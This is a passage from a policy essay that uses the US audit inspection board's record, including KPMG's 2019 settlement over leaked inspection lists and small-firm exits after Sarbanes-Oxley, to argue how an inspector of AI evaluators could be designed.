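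The board's other results are less encouraging. In 2023, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these rates are high after two decades of inspections.

Firms have also tried to cheat on inspections. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let KPMG's staff improve the files beforehand. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An inspector of AI evaluators would recruit from an even smaller group, so it would need to keep secret which evaluations it planned to inspect and limit moves between inspecting and evaluating jobs.

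It would also have to avoid shrinking a field that is already too small. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) reports that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Those firms had generally been worse than the ones that stayed, so investors may have gained. But AI has only a handful of qualified evaluators, and if two left because they couldn't afford the paperwork, nobody would examine some risks.

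An inspector could start by checking a few reports a year. It would need the evaluator's unredacted evidence and, for some tests, access to the same model, so developers would have to agree or the law would have to compel them. Without that access, the inspector could check whether a conclusion followed from the evaluator's files, but not whether the developer had withheld something from the evaluator.

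The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but it publishes criticism of a firm's overall quality controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year. A similar rule would suit small nonprofits, which might not survive the publicity from a first mistake. A year is probably too long for AI, since developers may release several new models in that time relying on the same evaluator's work.
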